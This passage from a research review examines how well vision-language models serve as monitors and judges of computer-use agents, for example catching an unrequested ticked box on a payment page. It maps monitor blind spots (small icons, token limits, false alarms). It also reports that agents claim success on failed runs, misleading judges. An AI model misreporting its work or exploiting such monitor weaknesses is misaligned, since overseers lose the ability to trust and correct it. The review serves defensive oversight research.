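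Models may miss many changes because they have to find them unaided. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) gave models two images and four statements about them: the real difference, two plausible false ones, and a claim that there was no difference, which was never correct. Kimi K2.5, which found 36.4% of DiffSpot's changes, chose the right statement for 88.8% of the changes in overall colour, noise, texture and lighting. The comparison is rough, because most of VDiff-Bench's images are not screens and many of the changes affect the whole picture. Still, confirming a named possibility is plausibly easier than searching for an unnamed one. If so, a monitor should do better when asked "Is any box ticked that the user did not request?" than when asked "Is anything wrong?"

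No DiffSpot scores for later models appear to have been published as of December 2026. Newer models did not reliably do better on VDiff-Bench. On the same group of changes, Kimi K3 scored 82.8%, slightly below its predecessor, and Grok 4.3 scored 40.7%.

*ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in a setup closer to the monitor's. Each model received one phone screenshot, with no second one for comparison, and had to draw a box around anything wrong with it. The researchers again created the faults in code, for example by breaking a word in the middle or swapping in an icon of a different style. Five leading models found 47% to 72% of the text layout faults but only 5% to 19% of the mismatched icons. Some of these misses were boxes drawn in the wrong place, and many of the icons looked normal to anyone unfamiliar with the phone's design rules.

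The false alarms are more troubling. The five models flagged between 18% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 62% (Claude Opus 5.5) of the real screenshots that had no known fault. Of the five models with the highest recall in DiffSpot, where models could compare two pictures, three raised almost no false alarms and the other two flagged 9% and 13% of the unchanged pairs. Part of the difference may come from the task, since design faults are partly a matter of taste and some "clean" screens had real flaws. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found that 85 had wrong labels, although leaving them out barely changed the overall scores. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 18% would interrupt about 180 of every 1,000 correct payments. Training can lower that rate. A small model that Sun and colleagues trained for the task, which reported only confident findings, flagged 2% of the real clean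 screenshots, but it found only 5% of the foreign icons.

### Telling harmless changes from important ones

An operator could give the monitor a screenshot from earlier in the run for comparison. Ordinary software could then detect every changed pixel. But most changes between two steps are expected, and the monitor would have to pick out the few that matter.

Software testers have the same problem when they compare a new version of a website with the old one. In *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) built a test for it from 9,906 pairs of web-page screenshots. In 8,583 pairs, the change is one a tester would want to know about, such as a new price or a missing button. In the other 1,323, the change is trivial, such as a slight shift in position, and the right answer is "no change".

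| Method | Reported important changes | Stayed silent on trivial ones |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pixel comparison | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel comparison with some tolerance | 97.9% | 6.7% |
| Four small models trained on the task | 94–96% | 86–97% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 65.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, untrained | 79.4% | 21.6% |

The first column counts any report of a change, even if the description is wrong. The two untrained VLMs are small and old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The results for the trained models are more informative because they show that a model can learn to separate the two kinds of change. But the models learn the researchers' idea of what is trivial, which includes updated usernames and dates because these vary from one visit to the next. On a payment page, a different name may mean a different payee, so an operator who trained a monitor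 this way would need to write a new list of trivial changes.

### Ticks, icons and screen states

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *See, Think, Act*, tested whether agents correctly handle controls whose meaning depends entirely on their state, like the ticked "save as default" box. They gathered phone screenshots from public datasets, had two VLMs label each switch or tick box as on or off, and kept only the labels on which both agreed. They then paired each of the 40,918 controls with two instructions. One required a click, such as "turn off notifications" when notifications were on. The other asked for the state that the screen already showed, so the correct response was to leave the control alone and report that the task was complete.

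GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 40%, in large part because they clicked in the wrong place. When a click was needed, they nearly always chose to click but hit the right spot only about 20% of the time. This weakness doesn't affect a monitor, which doesn't click. The results for six open models show the decision to click separately from where the click landed. These six models wrongly declared the task complete in fewer than 4% of the cases that needed a click, but clicked in 21% to 64% of the cases where the control was already set correctly.

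These needless clicks don't prove that the agents misread the screen. An instruction to turn something on usually calls for a click, so an agent may click without checking the control. When Wu and colleagues told one agent, UI-TARS-7B, to work out the current state and the desired state before deciding, its needless clicks fell from 48% to 28%, but its failures to make a needed click rose from 2% to 9%. Training was far more effective, and all four agents that received it chose correctly about 96% of the time.

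The 96% figure is uncertain because the researchers checked 200 of the labels by hand and found only 91% of the on-or-off states to be right. If the same error rate holds throughout, an agent that agrees with 96% of the labels is right between 87% and 95% of the time. Even so, a trained model can evidently tell whether most boxes are ticked. The payment page is harder in another way, because the benchmark's instructions named the control and its intended state, whereas the user who wants to pay Harlow Joinery never mentions the box.

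A monitor that has not been told about the box must first notice it. In *MUIAnno*, Parvez, Mufti and colleagues (2026) asked five models to list every element on 1,000 iPhone screens, with its type and position. Interface designers had marked 27,367 elements by hand, or about 27 per screen. GPT-5.4 did best, with a recall of 0.75, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.69 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.58. Parvez and colleagues report that the models were worse at detecting or locating small icons, status indicators and tightly packed elements than large buttons and blocks of text.

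At a recall of 0.75, a model fails on about seven elements per screen, but it may not have overlooked them all. An element also counts as missed if the model gives it the wrong type, or if the predicted and true rectangles overlap by less than half of their combined area. The overlap rule is stricter for small elements: a rectangle of the right size fails if it is more than 8 pixels too far to one side of a tick box 24 pixels wide, but it can be 80 pixels off for a button 240 pixels wide and still pass. A monitor that placed the tick box 10 pixels too far to the left could still read the tick, so these scores probably overstate how often it would miss the box altogether.

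Agents also misread screens during ordinary work. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, studied the failures of GPT-5.4-mini on 316 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. One of their categories, "visual state misunderstanding", covers cases where the agent is wrong about what the screen currently shows, such as whether a menu is open, which object is selected or whether a box is ticked. On the payment page, a monitor would make this kind of error if it thought the list of suggested payees was still open after the agent had chosen Harlew Joinery.

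A language model that examined the records found such a misreading in 73.1% of the tasks. In AgentNetBench, a second benchmark that scores each action separately, the figure was 45.1%. Both numbers are high partly because of how the study counted. A desktop task could run to 50 steps, and one misreading at any step was enough to count the task. A failure could also belong to several categories, so misreading the screen was not always the only cause. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, and it completed only 18.3% of the desktop tasks.

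Choi and colleagues propose a remedy that includes something close to an action monitor. Before each step, a language model checks the recent screenshots and the proposed action, and blocks the action if it judges that the agent has gone wrong. The agent also receives cropped screenshots from similar past tasks. With both, the share of tasks with a misreading fell from 73.1% to 32.3%, and the success rate rose to 27.2%. With cropped screenshots but no checker, misreadings occurred in 68.3% of tasks. But the full system also chose its past examples more carefully, so the checker's contribution is unknown.

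## The case that misses come from too few pixels and too much to search

Some of these failures may come less from the model than from how the caller sent it the image. In their October 2026 study, Shi and colleagues argue that a caller can estimate both causes of a miss in advance: too few visual tokens per object, and too much to search and report in one call. The caller can remedy both without a new model by cutting the image into pieces and sending them separately.

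Shi and colleagues say their argument covers screenshots, but they tested it on architectural drawings, floor plans, photographs and artificial pictures. In each of about 187,000 requests, a model received an image and a picture of one target, usually a symbol, and had to give the position of every copy in the image. This differs from monitoring, where the model seldom has a picture of the fault it should find.

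### Tokens per object

Tokens per object (S) is the number of visual tokens that an object spans along one side in the image the model receives:

S = *m* × *s* / *t*

Here *m* is the object's size in pixels in the original image (for an oblong object, the square root of its width times its height). The scale *s* is the number of pixels the model receives for each original pixel, and *t* is the side length of a token in pixels. If a screenshot is shrunk to half its original width, a 16-pixel icon becomes 8 pixels wide, a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel token.

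The token limit puts a ceiling on S. An image *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high covers *W* × *H* × *s*² pixels after scaling, and a model that accepts *N* tokens can take in at most *N* × *t*² pixels. Solving for *s* and putting the result into the first formula gives:

S ≤ *m* × √(*N* / (*W* × *H*))

A 16-pixel-wide icon on a 3840-by-2160 screenshot sent within 2,500 tokens can span at most 16 × √(2,500 / 8,294,400), or about 0.28, of a token's width. This maximum doesn't depend on how many pixels each token covers. Because of the square root, doubling the token limit raises it by only 41%.

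This formula applies to GPT, Claude and Qwen models, which scale an image to fit their limit. Gemini models pad every image to a square and lay a fixed grid of tokens over it, so some tokens cover only padding when the screenshot is wide. Gemini 4's grid is about 33 tokens on each side, so the icon would span 0.14 tokens.

If a low S causes misses, giving a model more tokens for the same picture should reduce them. This can be tested on Gemini 3.8 because the caller can change its token budget without changing the image. The model found 44% of 8-pixel symbols with about 257 tokens, 54% with 1,090 and 71% with 2,210. On floor plans, moving from the smallest budget to the middle one raised F1 by 0.17 where S had been below 1.5 and by only 0.05 elsewhere. The largest budget added little more. F1 here combines recall and precision for locating objects in an image, not for detecting unsafe actions.

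For nine of ten models, scores on individual architectural drawings also tracked an upper limit that the researchers had calculated from the token grid before querying any model. But the model matters too. With the same grid and the same pictures, the share of symbols Gemini 3.8 found was 58 percentage points higher than the share Gemini 2.5 found.

Shi and colleagues also measured how large S must be for a model to reach 90% in both recall and precision on clean artificial pictures. Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76, and Gemini 4, which receives the same number of tokens per image, needed 0.29. The table compares the S that the newest models needed in the tests with the S that a 4K screenshot would give them, calculated from the formulas.

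| Model and image setting | S of a 16-pixel icon | S of a 24-pixel tick box | S needed for 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1, 2,500 tokens | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6.1, full size | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Only GPT-6.1 at full size would receive enough tokens for the tick box, and no model would receive enough for the icon. On the payment page, even GPT-6.1 may receive too few, because the monitor has to see the tick, which is smaller than the box around it.

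An operator can work these numbers out before sending an image, since Anthropic publishes code for its resizing rule and OpenAI describes its own step by step. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, GPT-5.6 rejects a 6000-by-6000 image at full size but accepts it at "high" after shrinking it to 2,500 tokens. A 24-pixel tick box in that image would be 0.2 tokens wide, and the operator would get no error. Anthropic lets callers ask for an error when an image is too large, which would be a sensible setting for a monitor.

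### Load per call

Load per call (L) is how much one request must search and report. It has no simple formula, so Shi and colleagues use the number of targets in the image as a rough measure. They also derive a minimum for the reporting part, in bits. To locate *n* objects scattered over an area *A*, each to within a distance *τ*, an answer must carry about:

*n* × log₂(*A* / (*n* × π × *τ*²)) bits

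The fraction compares the area available to each object with the area of the small disc in which a reported position counts as correct. For 20 tick boxes on a 4K screen, with a tolerance of 12 pixels, the total is about 197 bits, or just under 10 bits per box. An answer containing half that much information can locate roughly half the boxes at most. A monitor that answers only "flag" or "allow" has to report almost none of this information, but it still has to search the screen.

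The packing test comes closest to isolating the effect of search. Shi and colleagues cut 14 large drawings into tiles and sent them to GPT-5.6 either singly or joined into one image, always at the same scale. Recall was 0.77 for single tiles, 0.74 for two, 0.68 for four and 0.47 for eight. Only the drop at eight tiles is too large to attribute to chance. Joining tiles did not change the number of tokens per symbol, and half of the eight-tile images contained four or fewer symbols that the model had to report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 0.98 to 0.88, but its larger packed images exceeded the token limit, so S fell too.

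One test on floor plans resembles the task of reading a form on a busy desktop. The researchers scored GPT-5.6 on one block of a plan, first alone and then with eight other blocks around it in the same image. Its F1 on that block fell by 0.22 when the other blocks were added. The larger image also gave each symbol fewer tokens, but F1 fell by about the same amount on the plans where S stayed above 1.

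Newer models handle more symbols at once. With S held at 1.5, GPT-6.1 found all 324 symbols in each test image, whereas GPT-5.6 found 29%. Claude Opus 5.5 found at least 97% in images with up to 128 symbols. At 196, it found every symbol in ten of the 12 images and returned an empty list for the other two. This failure is awkward for a monitor because an empty list of problems is also what it would return for a page with nothing wrong.

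### Splitting an image safely

Splitting an image gives the model less to process in each call and leaves room to enlarge each piece. But a bad split can make the model miss objects it would have found in the whole image. Shi and colleagues prove that splitting does not lower expected recall if no piece shows an object at a smaller scale than the whole image did and neighbouring pieces overlap by the width of one object.

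The proof assumes that, on average, giving an object more tokens does not make the model less likely to find it, and neither does removing content around it. Because the pieces overlap, each object in the whole image appears complete in at least one of them. The caller could produce that piece by cropping the whole image, which removes content, and then perhaps enlarging the crop, which adds tokens. By assumption, neither step lowers the chance of finding objects on average. Summing over all the objects gives the result.

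Each condition prevents a mistake. A common recipe is to rescale every drawing so that its symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cut it up. On one small drawing the symbols were already wider than that, so the recipe shrank them, reducing S from 2.86 to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75. The recipe lowered recall in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and data where it shrank some images. Cutting the researchers' images into quarters without overlap left 9% to 19% of the targets on a cut or too close to one for the guarantee to apply.

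The practical rule is to calculate S for the whole image, then use that value or 1.5, whichever is larger. The caller cuts the image into the largest overlapping pieces that fit the token limit at that S and sends them one by one. The 1.5 minimum is cautious, since it is above the value at which any tested model found half the targets.

The assumptions held up fairly well. Shi and colleagues built 40 comparisons in which, under these assumptions, one way of sending an image should do at least as well as another. The results clearly matched the prediction in 24 comparisons and clearly contradicted it in none. Of 89 further comparisons from their other experiments, 60 clearly agreed with the predictions and four disagreed. All four involved OpenAI models that received unusually large images.

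The guarantee is only relative to how well the model does on the whole screenshot. If it finds half the ticked boxes there, it should find at least half in the pieces, but it may still miss the one that matters. The guarantee also doesn't cover false alarms, which could add up in a monitor that stops the agent whenever any piece looks wrong. If each of 16 pieces has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would wrongly stop about 15% of safe steps.

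### The price of seeing a whole screen

At a chosen S, an object-sized square takes S² tokens, so covering the whole image takes at least:

(*W* × *H* / *m*²) × S² tokens

A 4K screen fits 32,400 icon-sized squares, 240 across and 135 down, if each icon is 16 pixels across. At S = 1.5, each square takes 2.25 tokens, so the whole screen takes 72,900. Shi and colleagues' formula for overlapping pieces raises the minimum on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 75,300. An ordinary screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the guide to its screen-control feature.

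At Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, the pieces would cost about 30 cents per step, compared with about 2 cents for one shrunken 4K screenshot. Over a run of 50 steps, the pieces would cost about $15 and the shrunken screenshots 96 cents, excluding the instructions sent with every call and the model's answers. The monitor would need at least 16 calls per step on Opus 5.5, or 10 on GPT-6.1 with the researchers' limit of 8,192 tokens per piece. It could make the calls all at once, but the agent would have to wait for the slowest. These are also minimum figures, and in the researchers' tests the rule used between 1.6 and 3.5 times the minimum.

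Few operators would pay that to check every click, but they could reduce the cost by using a smaller screen. An agent often works in a virtual machine whose display size the operator chooses, and Anthropic advises against going above 1920 by 1080. If the icon is still 16 pixels wide at that size, the minimum falls to a quarter, about 18,200 tokens. A monitor could also enlarge only the part of the screen that matters. A payment form of 800 by 600 pixels needs about 4,200 tokens at S = 1.5, which fits in a single Opus 5.5 call. However, something has to decide which part matters, and the ticked box may lie outside it. Comparing pixels with the last screenshot could narrow the choice to the areas that have changed.

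Better models also reduce the token count quickly, because it depends on the square of S. If an operator used the levels measured on clean pictures instead of 1.5, the minimum for the full 4K screen would be about 10,500 tokens for GPT-6.1 and 2,700 for Gemini 4. Real screens are messier than those pictures, so relying on those levels would be risky until someone had tested them on screenshots.

### Results on two sets of drawings

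Shi and colleagues compared the rule with a single whole-image call on two sets of images. The first was 34 of the 40 architectural drawings in LegendSpot, their own benchmark, where the model must find every copy of a symbol from the drawing's legend. The second was 60 floor plans, each assembled from nine blocks of a larger drawing.

| Drawings | Model | Recall, whole image | Recall, split | Precision, whole image | Precision, split | Input tokens, split ÷ whole |
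|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LegendSpot | GPT-6.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 8.6 |
| LegendSpot | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92* | 5.2 |
| LegendSpot | Gemini 4 | 0.85 | 0.98* | 0.89 | 0.93 | 7.5 |
| Floor plans | GPT-6.1 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 4.4 |
| Floor plans | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 3.1 |
| Floor plans | Gemini 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.83* | 6.7 |

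Of the six changes in recall, five were increases, but only Gemini 4's on LegendSpot was statistically significant (marked with an asterisk). The older Gemini 3.8 gained more from splitting, from 0.62 to 0.90 on LegendSpot and from 0.25 to 0.43 on the floor plans. Switching from Gemini 3.8 to Gemini 4 without splitting raised LegendSpot recall from 0.62 to 0.85, which is most of the gain that splitting gave Gemini 3.8.

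The comparison somewhat favors splitting, because the whole-image calls used images scaled to at most 1,600 pixels on the longer side, well below what GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 accept. A single larger image might have produced part of the gain.

On the floor plans, even with S at 1.5 or higher, GPT-6.1 missed about four in ten symbols, so a shortage of tokens can't be the main reason. Load may explain some of the misses, because the rule left 49 of GPT-6.1's 60 plans in one piece. Cutting the plans into much smaller pieces raised Gemini 3.8's recall by a further 0.13 but made almost no difference for Gemini 4. The task was also harder, because the example symbol came from the first block and nearly half of the copies in the other blocks differed from it in size by more than 20%. A monitor has to cope with such variation too, since tick boxes don't look the same on every website.

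When a symbol always looks the same, ordinary software can find it about as well as a VLM. Template matching, which slides a picture of the symbol across the drawing and measures the similarity at each position, scored an F1 of 0.87 on LegendSpot. Opus 5.5 scored 0.81 on whole images and 0.90 with splitting. On ten other drawings, where the example came from a general symbol library, template matching's F1 fell to 0.38, and every VLM method the researchers tried did far better.

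### Models that choose their own crops

A developer can give the model a zoom tool instead of cutting up the image in advance. Shi and colleagues gave four models an overview of each drawing and a tool that they could call up to 20 times to crop any region from the original. For three of the models, the table shows F1 on the 14 largest drawings and average input tokens per drawing across all 34. The fixed tiles come from the 44-pixel recipe or, for Gemini, an equivalent.

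| Model | Whole image | Fixed tiles | Own crops | Tokens, fixed tiles | Tokens, own crops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 16,800 | 29,300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 20,600 | 11,300 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 96,900 | 376,300 |

GPT-5.6 zoomed about 11 times per drawing, and on several drawings it began by splitting the whole sheet into a regular grid of crops. Claude Sonnet 5.5 zoomed fewer than three times on average and not at all on nine of the 20 small drawings. Its advantage over fixed tiles on the largest drawings is small enough to be due to chance.

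The Gemini agent did badly because it had to convert coordinates from each crop back to the overview, and it got many positions wrong. It still gave the exact number of symbols on 68% of the drawings. The fourth model, Qwen3-VL, had the same trouble and scored 0.21 over all the drawings, compared with 0.62 with tiles. This problem may not matter for a monitor that only has to report whether a box is ticked, since it could skip the conversion.

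The researchers also tested which part of zooming helps. Showing GPT-5.6 one region at a time, at the overview's scale, brought no clear gain. Enlarging the same crops raised its F1 by 0.11, and taking them from the original drawing added almost nothing. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, taking the crops from the original drawing brought the clearest gain, raising F1 by 0.09. Enlarging an image can help a model use the detail in it, but can't restore detail that an earlier resize removed. A trajectory judge that works from shrunken screenshots therefore can't recover the tick by zooming in, and the operator would have to save the screenshots at full size.

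Anthropic's computer-use tool now has zoom on by default, whereas developers had to enable it in the previous version. Zoom captures a region of the screen at full resolution. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it when a question concerns small text or a specific element that it can't make out in the screenshot. If the model isn't zooming when it should, Anthropic suggests asking about a particular region or element instead of the whole screen. That could help with the amount and the recipient, but not with a tick box that nobody thought to ask about. Models with cropping tools don't always use them, as Vo and colleagues found with o4-mini, so an operator may prefer to enlarge certain regions every time.

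### What tokens and load leave unexplained

Sending more pixels sometimes lowers accuracy. Shi and colleagues sent the 14 largest drawings to GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's full-size setting, with reasoning switched on, and its F1 was 0.33, compared with 0.89 for versions at most 1,600 pixels wide or high. At full size, the model often reported about the right number of symbols but in the wrong places, and shifting or rescaling its answers did not fix the errors. OpenAI recommends this setting for small objects, and according to its *Computer use*, the setting also improves click accuracy. The result and the advice may both be right, because the drawings measured up to about 11,500 pixels on the long side, three times the width of a 4K screen, and the problem may not arise with screenshots. Shi and colleagues suggest sending a few regions at different sizes and comparing the answers before relying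 on such a setting.

Schild and de Melo found instability at ordinary sizes too, though in smaller and mostly older open models. In *Can't Find Waldo* (September 2026), they asked 1,000 questions about images, then asked each one again after altering the image without changing its content, for example by enlarging it or adding a white border. They attribute the resulting errors to three causes: shrinking that destroys detail, token boundaries and scales that fit the content poorly, and attention spread over too many uninformative tokens.

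Many answers changed between versions. Llama 3.2 got about half of the questions wrong at first, but only 11.4% wrong in every version. By one of the study's two robustness scores, between 29% and 49% of the initially wrong answers became right on average across all the models and types of change. Some of these corrections were probably luck, since several of the question sets offer only a few possible answers. Correct answers also became wrong, so a monitor built on such a model could approve a payment page at one window size and flag the same page at another.

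Some of the results don't fit the three causes neatly. Placing a picture in the top left corner of the white canvas keeps its original alignment with the token grid, at least in models that do not resize, so it should have been the safer position. The models did worse there than with the picture in the centre, which Schild and de Melo attribute to a learned preference for central content. Borders on two sides lowered accuracy by 5% to 18%, more than borders on all sides did, even though they add fewer tokens. This suggests that the main problem is unusual image shapes rather than diluted attention. The same problem could affect a monitor that receives long, narrow crops, such as a single row of a table.

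Enlarging the image had unpredictable effects. Several models improved when the image grew by half and then declined as it grew further, while others declined at once. Qwen3-VL-8B handled borders well and enlargement poorly, and Pixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, did the reverse. These results are some evidence against Shi and colleagues' assumption that more tokens for the same content do not hurt performance. Shi and colleagues tested larger and newer models on a single kind of task, so an operator who uses a small open model as a monitor should not assume the same. However, when Schild and de Melo painted over everything irrelevant to the question, all the models they tested did better, which supports Shi and colleagues and is expected from the argument about load.

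The wording of a request can matter more than either S or L. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to find objects in photographs, first with instructions written for engineering drawings and then with neutral ones. On photographs with large objects, where S was about 2.4, changing the wording raised F1 from 0.40 to 0.91, while the pictures, the tokens and the objects to find stayed the same.

Splitting may also separate facts that a monitor has to read together. Shi and colleagues' guarantee covers tasks in which each object has one position and one answer, such as whether a box is ticked. Whether the tick is harmful depends on the label beside it. An overlap as wide as the tick box keeps the box whole but may leave its label, "save as default", in the next piece. The operator could widen the overlap to fit both the box and its label, with some extra computation. Relations between distant parts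 of the screen are harder to preserve. If the payment page listed an identical payment to Harlow Joinery from the day before, far from the amount field, neither piece would look wrong alone. The researchers did not test such cases, so this weakness is an inference from the limits of their proof. An operator could reduce it by having the model write down what each piece contains and then judge the combined notes, but any detail missing from the notes would still be lost.

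## The case that monitors fail more in using evidence than in seeing it

A monitor could read 4800.00 correctly and still allow the payment because the agent had said the amount was right. In OSReward, Sun and colleagues trace many wrong verdicts to this kind of trust in the agent's account. Their judges decided whether an agent had completed its task, so applying the finding to a monitor that looks for unsafe actions is an inference.

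A direct test would ask the monitor what the amount field reads and, separately, whether to allow the payment. If the field wrongly shows 4800.00, a monitor that answers "4800.00" and "allow" has seen the error and misjudged it. The main studies of monitors and judges did not run this test. Their evidence is indirect because they instead removed part of the model's input, supplied the screen as text, or changed the questions the model had to work through.

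### Failed runs that judges accept

OSReward contains 1,019 runs, of which 440 succeeded and 579 failed. In each run, an agent built on a Claude, Gemini, Kimi or Qwen model took up to 100 steps on websites, Android phones, Windows or Ubuntu. Three people independently labelled each run after reviewing every screenshot, action and stated thought. They agreed on 75% of the runs they saw, and senior reviewers decided the rest.

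Sun and colleagues then tested 27 VLMs as judges. They also picked out a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones the labellers had disagreed on. Of the 284 runs, 70% were failures. The table shows seven of the judges.

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Accuracy, hard set | Hard failures caught | Hard successes accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% |
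| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 87.8% | 91.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 86.2% | 90.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 80.3% | 97.5% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 92.2% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 77.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 69.0% | 96.8% | 39.4% | 17.2% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 54.9% | 99.1% | 31.4% | 2.5% | 97.7% |

Every judge lost at least 20 points on the hard set, and the average fell to 52%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, the same as a judge that always answered "fail" would score, because 69.7% of the set are failures. The two recall columns are a fairer measure. Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of the failures and accepted about 70% of the successes, whereas a judge that always answered "fail" would accept no successes.

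Most of the 27 judges erred towards acceptance. Overall, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and accepting an unfinished task made up two-thirds of all errors. GPT-5.2 was among the exceptions, wrongly rejecting about 119 runs and wrongly accepting about 45, going by the recall figures. But a typical judge from this list, used as a monitor, would raise few false alarms and miss many failures.

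### Changing what the judge receives

The usual input consisted of the last five screenshots, with a red marker at each click, and the agent's text. Sun and colleagues changed one part of this input at a time to find out what drove the verdicts.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and the last two | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
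| No click markers | no loss | 5–7% |
| No stated reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No stated reasoning and no actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Nothing changed, but the judge answered again with some randomness | about none | 6–9% |

Changing the screenshots therefore altered no more verdicts than asking the same question twice. Varying the number of final screenshots from one to 16 changed accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. Removing all the agent's text reduced accuracy far more, especially on websites, where the loss was several times the average. Sun and colleagues conclude that the verdict depends mainly on the text and that this explains the bias, because an agent that announces success at the end of a failed run misleads a judge that relies on its account. The instructions had warned the judges that the history might wrongly claim success.

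The ablations don't fully support that explanation. Every judge had at least one screenshot, and the final screenshot alone may hold most of what the other four show. Accuracy also fell when the text was removed, so the text helped more often than it misled. Much of that benefit evidently came from the list of actions, since removing only the stated reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The action list is real evidence, and a monitor should use it. The danger is the agent's opinion of its own work, but the ablations measure only how removing that opinion changed overall accuracy, not whether judges accepted fewer failures without it.

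Judges also make many errors when they see no account from the agent, and these errors can't come from trusting one. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave five older VLMs only the task instruction and the final screenshot, and asked whether the task was done. GPT-4o was right about 91% of macOS tasks, 77% of Linux tasks and 71% of Windows tasks. The weakest model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, scored 82%, 68% and 66%. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that many tasks depend on hidden system state, or on brief changes that may not appear in one screenshot, so in some cases the model may have had no way of knowing.

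OSReward varied how many screenshots a judge saw but not how legible they were. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods on each of five models, using 931 human-labelled runs of phone agents from 68 apps. Accuracies ranged from 76% to 91%. For one method, the study also varied legibility, comparing more screenshots with fewer, sharper ones at about the same cost.

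| Screenshots sent | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16, each with 1/4 of the original pixels | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48, each with 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192, each with 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

The judge scored four to five points lower at the blurriest setting, even though it saw 12 times as many screenshots. Legibility therefore matters once the images are bad enough, which the OSReward result doesn't rule out. The two sharper settings differed by less than a point, so a moderate loss of detail seldom changed the verdict on these tasks.

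Another of the six methods used hardly any images. It gave the model the list of actions and a text description of the elements on each screen, with screenshots only where the text was missing. With GPT-5-mini, this judge was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the best screenshot method on that model. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the figures were 84.6% and 85.7%. A judge that reads the screen as text doesn't have to make out small print, yet this one misjudged at least one run in nine on every model that Wang and colleagues tried. Removing most of the visual work didn't remove most of the errors. This doesn't prove that the screenshot judges' errors were non-visual, because the two methods may have failed on different runs and text descriptions can leave things out.

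Wang and colleagues also found that adding the agent's stated reasoning to three full-resolution screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen's unchanged. The GPT-5-mini gain is close to the 1.8 points in OSReward, so the agent's explanations seem to matter less for overall accuracy than the record of what it did.

### Failures that only the screen reveals

OSReward also contains a finding that counts against this view. Its annotators recorded what went wrong in each failed run. On the hard set, judges had most trouble with runs in which the agent had made a perception error, such as misreading text or missing an error message. Action errors, where the agent chose the right target but clicked or typed wrongly, were the next hardest. Judges caught planning errors more easily because the agent's text spelled out the bad plan. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges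 have room to improve in reading the screen and verifying completion, rather than in high-level reasoning.

One of their examples resembles the payment page. An agent reached the statistics page for Nvidia's stock and had to find its beta, a measure of how strongly the price moves with the market. It misread both the value and the period it covered. In another example, an agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the data it referred to was plainly not zero. In both, the detail that decided the verdict took up very little of the screen.

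The two findings are compatible, because a judge that relies on the agent's account will miss whatever the agent misreported. If the agent misreports an amount as $480.00, the judge can catch the error only by rereading the field. A judge that misses the error may not have checked the field, or may have checked and misread it too. The second is quite likely if the agent and the judge are similar models. The labels don't show which happened, because they describe the agent's mistake and not the judge's.

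More reasoning helps judges only a little. A stronger reasoning setting added 2.8 points for the weakest model tested and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.5 rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest. If judges had all the facts but reasoned carelessly, the gains should be larger. The result is consistent with judges that lack a fact, but also with judges that habitually give the agent the benefit of the doubt.

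Training gives better evidence of such a habit. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on nearly 100,000 judgements.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Average of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All runs, before training | 59.9% | 98.9% | 79.4% |
| All runs, after | 86.0% | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| Hard set, before | 14.1% | 97.7% | 55.9% |
| Hard set, after | 57.6% | 66.3% | 61.9% |

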